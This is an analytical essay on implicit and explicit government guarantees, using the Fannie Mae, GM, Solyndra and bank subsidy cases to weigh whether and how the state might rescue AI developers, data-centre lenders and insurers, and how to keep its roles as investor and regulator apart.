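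Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are the classic case of an implied government guarantee. These American companies buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee bonds backed by them. Congress created them, but private shareholders owned them. Although their bond documents said that the United States did not guarantee the debt, investors assumed that it did. In *The GSE Implicit Subsidy and the Value of Government Ambiguity* (2005), the Federal Reserve economist Wayne Passmore estimated that the companies borrowed at rates about 0.4 percentage points lower than comparable private firms did. He valued all the future benefits at $122–182 billion and found that they lowered mortgage rates by only about 0.07 points, so shareholders kept much of the gain. Economists hired by Fannie Mae objected to his choice of comparison firms and thought homebuyers gained more.

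Investors had assumed that the government would stand behind Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and they were right. In September 2008 the government took control of both companies, and the Treasury eventually put in about $191 billion. Bondholders lost nothing. The companies later paid the Treasury about $300 billion in dividends, so taxpayers came out ahead in cash, but any private investor would have demanded a high return for taking on that risk in 2008.

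The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2014 applied all three methods to large banks. It estimated the implicit subsidy for 2012 at $15–70 billion in the United States and $90–300 billion in the euro area. The ranges are wide largely because the methods gave different results. The same year, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, ran 42 statistical models. They showed that the largest American banks had borrowed more cheaply than smaller ones during the crisis, but by 2013 more than half of the models showed that the largest banks paid more.

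*The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, by Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu, compares the price of insuring the largest American banks' debt against default with the risk of insolvency implied by the banks' share prices. For the same risk of insolvency, creditors charged much more after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008 than before. This is probably because the government had let Lehman's creditors take losses, and because later laws gave regulators a way to close a large bank and made such banks issue debt designed to absorb losses.

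Their result applies to bondholders of the very largest banks. In March 2023 regulators protected every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, including those with balances above the insurance limit, though neither was on the official list of globally important banks. The deposit insurer then charged other banks for the cost. A reform can therefore persuade one group of creditors that they will lose money, but regulators may still rescue another group.

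### What explicit support has cost

By December 2008 General Motors and Chrysler were about to run out of cash. The House of Representatives passed a $14 billion loan bill, but the Senate blocked it. Eight days later President Bush lent the companies money anyway, using funds that Congress had approved in October for the financial system.

The US government put about $80 billion into GM, Chrysler and their finance arms and recovered about $70 billion. Both carmakers went through bankruptcy, which wiped out GM's shareholders and cost its bondholders most of their money. Defenders of the rescue say that liquidation would have cost the government far more in unemployment pay and lost taxes. That is plausible for 2009, when no private lender would have financed a bankruptcy of that size, though the losses would have been partly offset as some buyers switched to cars made in other American factories.

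The US Energy Department's loan programme offered explicit support from the start. In 2009 the department guaranteed $535 million of borrowing by Solyndra, a maker of solar panels. The company drew about $528 million and went bankrupt in September 2011. Earlier that year, to try to keep the company alive, the department had agreed that investors who put in a further $75 million would be repaid ahead of taxpayers. The department acted like the creditor in Dewatripont and Maskin's model who funds a project a second time, except that it gave up repayment priority instead of providing more money.

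Solyndra made up about two-thirds of the programme's losses. In late 2014 the department reported losses of about $780 million, or 2.3 percent of roughly $34 billion in loans and guarantees, and $810 million in interest received. The government also had to borrow the money it lent, which some newspapers overlooked when they reported a profit. Allowing for that borrowing, the department estimated the lifetime cost at $2.2 billion, according to the Government Accountability Office's 2015 review.

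| Case | Promise before the failure | Public money | Money recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | None in law | About $191 billion | About $300 billion |
| GM, Chrysler and their finance arms | None | About $80 billion | About $70 billion |
| Solyndra | A signed guarantee | About $528 million | Very little |

The only signed promise led to by far the smallest public outlay, partly because officials had to set a limit before signing. The programme also spread its money over about 30 projects, so loan repayments from Tesla and others helped protect it against losses. Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus is three times as large as that whole portfolio and depends on one tenant, so a government that took Nvidia's place would not have that protection.

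### OpenAI and the word "backstop"

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI wrote to the White House's science office and asked the government to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and grid equipment. It also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers that supply the industry. On $10 billion of servers, the credit would cost the Treasury $3.5 billion, even if the data centre later failed.

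On 5 November OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that a government "backstop" could make financing cheaper and let companies borrow more against their chips. This accurately described what a guarantee does. That evening she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure and that the word had made her point unclear.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because the country had at least five leading developers and if one failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for American chip factories.

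Altman's statement is consistent with the October letter, which asked for guarantees for suppliers and a 35 percent tax credit for data centres. The statement is less reassuring than it sounds, because cheaper transformers and the tax credit would both lower the cost of OpenAI's campuses. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to the White House and later to Altman to ask what support the company had sought.

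Sacks's refusal of a rescue was an official's statement, and no law enforces it. Every Fannie Mae bond document disclaimed government backing, and investors were right to ignore the disclaimers. Sacks's reasoning is more likely than his promise to still apply under another adviser, because a government with several suppliers has less to fear from losing one.

Meanwhile the government had begun buying shares in technology companies. In August 2025 it took 9.9 percent of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants that Intel had already won. It also bought into MP Materials, which mines rare earths, and xLight, a start-up developing lasers for chip factories. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* counts direct investment, tax credits and faster government adoption of AI as a bailout that has already begun. But it defines a bailout as support that prevents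 a collapse, and Intel was the only one of these companies in serious trouble. Most of the measures are better described as subsidies to a growing industry.

### Whether lenders expect a rescue

Lenders in the Ohio deal wanted Nvidia to guarantee up to $105 billion. If they had counted on the federal government to repay OpenAI's debts, they would have lent to OpenAI at low rates without that guarantee. The deal is therefore fairly strong evidence that lenders don't expect the government to repay those debts, or at least don't rely on it.

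Older prices also suggest that creditors were not counting on a government rescue, since expecting one would have made them worry less about default. In 2025 CoreWeave sold unsecured bonds that paid 9 percent or more, about 5 percentage points above government debt. That December the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached its highest level since 2009, after Oracle had borrowed heavily to build for OpenAI.

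The main evidence for the opposite view is a January 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which found that AI companies paid about the same margins on private loans as other borrowers. Margins that look too low could be explained by a hidden guarantee, by optimism, or by competition among funds with money to invest. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need an independent estimate of each borrower's chance of default, and most neoclouds' SPVs and private developers have no share price that could be used to infer one. Anthropic has had a share price since November, so the method that Berndt and her colleagues used on banks could soon work for it, if investors also trade its debt.

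Even that test would miss part of the exposure. A lender might expect the government to let a developer fail but still protect the banks, insurers or bond market that had financed it. That expectation would affect an insurer's borrowing costs, which also reflect everything else the insurer owns.

### The permitting Act of December 2026

The most recent dispute concerns the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a law of nearly 500 pages on permits for energy and infrastructure. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, the House passed it by 249 to 176 on 1 December, and President Trump signed it on 3 December (Geman, 2026, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*). The law speeds up approvals for power lines, pipelines and power plants, narrows environmental reviews and limits lawsuits. Data centres are a small part of the text but stand to gain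 a lot, because access to power is their main obstacle (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*).

Several critics call the Act a bailout. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) use law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt and covert bailouts. Overt bailouts use cash or credit guarantees, while covert ones hide who benefits by helping distressed businesses through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer consider the Act a covert bailout, but concede that its text does not explicitly charge taxpayers for a rescue. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) calls it a "backdoor bailout". In *The AI Bailout begins with BAAJA* (2026), former Federal Reserve governor Sarah Bloom Raskin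 and Kristina Karlsson make a similar charge.

"Rescue" is a poor label for the Act, because a rescue gives a company more when it is failing, whereas a faster permit is worth most to a company that can afford to build. If OpenAI went bankrupt next year, the Act would not oblige the Treasury to pay anyone, so in Polackova's terms it adds no explicit contingent liability. Its critics have a better argument about scale. If the Act leads companies to build more campuses with borrowed money, more lenders will ask for help in a slump, and implicit liabilities grow with the number of people who would suffer without that help.

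Section 2107 of the Act moves costs away from the public by telling federal regulators to make large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (2026), a paper by the consultancy Grid Strategies that the charity Arnold Ventures supported, estimates that utilities could collect $55 billion of transmission costs from data centres, $35 billion more than under current policy. Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, gives the period as ten years, so the extra $35 billion averages $3.5 billion a year.

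Kircher and Cha (2026), in *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability*, point out that the firm federal rules cover only transmission, about 15 percent of a retail electricity bill. For the rest, the Act mostly describes steps that states may take. The firm rules therefore don't cover the cost of keeping power plants available, to which data centres added about $23 billion over three auctions in the PJM region. Evergreen Action, which supports the Act, argues in *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026) that it keeps families from paying if a data centre closes or never opens. That would address the problem of a utility building for one customer, but how well it works will depend largely on state regulators.

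Kircher and Cha also warn that higher grid charges could push developers to burn gas on site. Households elsewhere would then avoid paying for the power line, but people near the site would breathe the exhaust. Evergreen Action expects the opposite, because faster approval of power lines would reduce developers' need for their own turbines. Both effects are possible, and their relative size depends on how quickly utilities build the lines.

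The cost rule may soon cover fewer data centres. On 3 December the Senate passed a follow-up bill, S. 5848, that would exempt data centres used mainly for internet access, telecommunications and related services (Johnson, 2026, *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*). The House is likely to vote on 8 December, and the bill needs a two-thirds majority to pass. Earthjustice thinks the exemption could cover all cloud computing and AI services, but says the effect is uncertain. If the exemption is that broad, a large part of the $35 billion would return to other customers' bills.

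Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the Act neither simply favours data centres nor penalises them, which seems fair. A different measure in Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer's article matters more for AI safety. They write that on 12 November the White House urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. If agencies do so, developers will bear less of the cost of an attack like the one on Hugging Face, and Shavell's model predicts that even those with no debt will take less care.

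### How a rescue could begin

If a government rescues an AI company, it will probably be because the company's failure threatens something else the government feels bound to protect. Few politicians would vote to save the company's shareholders.

Defence is the oldest reason for government rescues. In 1971 Congress guaranteed $250 million of loans to Lockheed. The Senate approved the guarantee by one vote. Lockheed made military aircraft, but its trouble came mainly from a civilian airliner whose engines Rolls-Royce was building in Britain. Rolls-Royce had gone into receivership that February. The British government let the company fail, bought its aero-engine business and renegotiated the engine contract at a higher price. Britain kept the engines it needed for defence without taking on the old company's obligations. A government that depends on an AI developer's models for intelligence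 work could copy either approach.

Taxpayers can also bear losses when an American life insurer fails, though less visibly. State guaranty associations protect the insurer's policyholders, commonly up to $300,000 for a death benefit and $250,000 for an annuity. The associations hold little money in advance and collect it from the surviving insurers. Many states then let those insurers deduct part of the payment from their taxes over several years, so taxpayers cover some of the cost without a new legislative vote.

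Suppose an insurer has $100 billion of assets and $8 billion of capital. If it holds $5 billion of data-centre bonds and they lose 40 percent of their value, it loses $2 billion, a quarter of its capital. At that rate of loss, it would need to hold $20 billion of the bonds to lose all its capital. State rules limit how much an insurer may lend to one borrower, but they may not cover its combined holdings of bonds from several SPVs that depend on the same tenant. A regulator would have to add up exposure by tenant and guarantor, counting all bonds backed by Nvidia's promise towards a single total.

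Governments protect many pensions against investment losses. Where a state or city has promised its employees a fixed pension, taxpayers make up the losses. A federal insurer covers fixed pensions from private employers up to a limit. In 2021 Congress also voted money for failing plans that cover workers at many companies, one of which, the Central States fund, received about $36 billion. Savers with individual retirement accounts have no such protection and would bear the losses themselves. None of this would help an AI developer directly, but lenders to AI projects include institutions whose customers expect the government to cover their losses.

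Governments depend more directly on AI companies when public services use their products. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to offer their assistants to US federal agencies for $1 for the first year. Low prices encourage staff to build their work around a product, and switching gets harder as they use it more. An agency that can't move to a rival because its data and software aren't portable may want the government to keep its supplier running for a few months, as London did with Metronet. The government could do this without repaying any of the supplier's old debts.

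The central bank could provide the broadest rescue. Since 2010 the Federal Reserve has not been allowed to lend to save a single failing company, so any emergency programme must be open to many borrowers. In March 2020, as the pandemic froze credit markets, it announced that it would buy company bonds. Borrowing costs fell well before it bought any, and it eventually bought only about $14 billion. If AI losses caused a similar panic, a programme for all investment-grade companies would also help the large cloud companies and Nvidia, and through them their tenants. This would happen without a vote on AI, and it might not be called a bailout.

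### Letting the owner fail

In the United States, bankruptcy usually doesn't stop a company's service, although many of these routes are based on the assumption that it would. The company can keep operating under court protection while it cuts its debts or looks for a buyer. WorldCom, which carried a large share of the world's internet traffic and served federal agencies, went bankrupt in July 2002 in what was then the largest American case. Its network kept running without a government rescue. Bondholders recovered a little over a third of their money, and the company came out of bankruptcy in 2004 under the name MCI.

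Global Crossing, which had laid fibre-optic cables under the oceans, failed the same year with about $12 billion of debt. A Singaporean investor later bought control for $250 million. The cables were as useful as before, and the new owner could make money at prices that had ruined the old one. The same thing happened with Brisbane's tunnel.

A data-centre shell with a working grid connection should also remain usable if its owner fails. In Ohio, a company that wanted power quickly might pay well for the land, transmission lines and buildings. The chips are again the weak point because they lose value much faster than fibre, so creditors would do best to keep renting them out from the first day of bankruptcy, which a court can allow.

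Sacks's argument that rivals will replace a failed developer works well if the developer fails through its own mistakes. It works badly if customers lose interest in AI generally, because the rivals, the neoclouds and the guarantor would then all be short of money at once and the buildings would sell for little. Investors would take large losses, but a low sale price does not by itself stop the computers from running. Bankruptcy would therefore still be possible in a general slump, but it would take longer and put more pressure on politicians.

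An AI developer's most valuable asset may be its model weights, the files that hold what a model learned in training. Unlike a tunnel, they can be copied by a thief. If the developer goes bankrupt, the court has to seek a good price for creditors, and security staff and model testers might leave or lose their jobs in the first weeks. The government can block a sale to a foreign buyer on national security grounds, but that power doesn't fund security for the files in the meantime. A small public loan for security and monitoring, repaid before the older debts, would cover this gap without rescuing the developer's existing lenders.

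### Proposals for the next crisis

On 28 October 2026 two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, proposed a resolution against federal rescues of AI companies and of financial institutions that fail because they invested in them. It calls for failing companies to go into bankruptcy. *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) notes that the resolution is non-binding. The Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, wants Democrats to reject public money "under any circumstance", according to *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026). Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for rescues after a crash.

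The main benefit of a pledge not to fund rescues is that lenders who believed it would lend more carefully today. But the legislature that makes the pledge won't be the one that faces the crisis. A ban that covers every financial institution is the hardest to believe, because protecting ordinary savers is popular. A narrower rule would be more credible. It could allow public money to protect policyholders and depositors, and to pay for essential services during a bankruptcy, but not to repay anyone who lent to an AI company. It would also have to close off other funds that a president could use, because in 2008 the president found money elsewhere after the Senate refused to help the car makers.

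The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University, has argued for "public AI", meaning computing and models that the government itself owns and runs. In a crash, a government that took this approach could buy empty data centres at market prices. The old shareholders and lenders would bear their losses first, as in Brisbane, and the public would own the data centres. The government would also take on the running costs and the risk that the chips were nearly obsolete, so it should buy only what it would use. Officials would have to resist paying more than the market price to help the sellers. Even without such help, a large public buyer would raise the market price by entering the market.

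Supporters of public finance worry instead that private investors will build too little compute or build it abroad. Tim Fist and Arnab Datta of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours faster innovation, have proposed that the government help with power, permits and finance for data centres whose operators meet strict security standards. This would give the state some influence over how companies guard their models, which a ban on support would not. Unless the state charges a fee equal to its expected loss, though, this support carries the same danger as the free guarantee in the earlier example.

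These proposals conflict less than their supporters suggest, because they apply at different times. A government could charge a proper price for support before a project is built, refuse to repay lenders if the project fails, and buy the remaining assets if it needs them. Refusing would be hardest if the government's own guarantee or shareholding was also at risk.

### The state as investor and regulator

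A government that owns shares in a company it regulates gains when the company's costs fall and its sales rise. The US government owns 9.9 percent of Intel, so it loses about $99 million for each $1 billion that Intel's market value drops. It agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, which limits its control but not its financial interest in the share price.

The conflict is clearer in export controls. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. The government restricts these chips on national security grounds, but under this arrangement it would earn money each time it judged a sale safe enough to approve.

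The GM rescue provides some evidence on whether government ownership softens safety regulation. The Treasury owned a large share of GM from 2009 until December 2013, starting at about 61 percent. A faulty ignition switch in some GM cars could turn off the engine and disable the airbags, and a compensation fund later linked it to 124 deaths. Federal safety officials considered a formal investigation in 2007 and 2010 but decided against it both times. The government had no stake in GM in 2007, so ownership can't fully explain these decisions, and reviewers later blamed weak analysis at the agency. GM began the recall in February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last shares, but reviewers did not find that the Treasury had delayed it.

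The 2009 bankruptcy used to rescue GM left responsibility for earlier crashes with the old company, which had little money. The new GM relied on this in court until judges partly rejected the argument. A rescue through bankruptcy can thus protect jobs and suppliers while leaving injured people with claims against a company that can pay them little. If a government restructured an AI developer this way, victims of an earlier attack by its models could face the same problem unless the government set money aside for them.

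*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro 2016) offers broader evidence from pollution and drinking-water law. It compared publicly and privately owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States, and found that the public ones broke the rules more often and were less likely to face penalties. Those public facilities belonged entirely to governments, usually local ones, whereas the federal government holds only small stakes in technology firms. Leniency could be weaker with a minority stake, because the state can still fine the company and let other shareholders pay most of the fine. It could also be stronger, because officials may want to protect the company's share price, a concern that doesn't arise with a city's water utility.

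Governments can keep their roles as shareholder and regulator apart. After 2008 Britain put its shares in rescued banks into a separate company, UK Financial Investments, which managed them at arm's length from ministers, while other bodies supervised the banks. The United States could do the same with its technology shares and bar the holding company from contacting the officials who test AI models or license chip exports. A separate company would not help with a revenue share, because the payment depends on the licensing decision itself, and the only way to remove that conflict completely is to stop charging for the licence.
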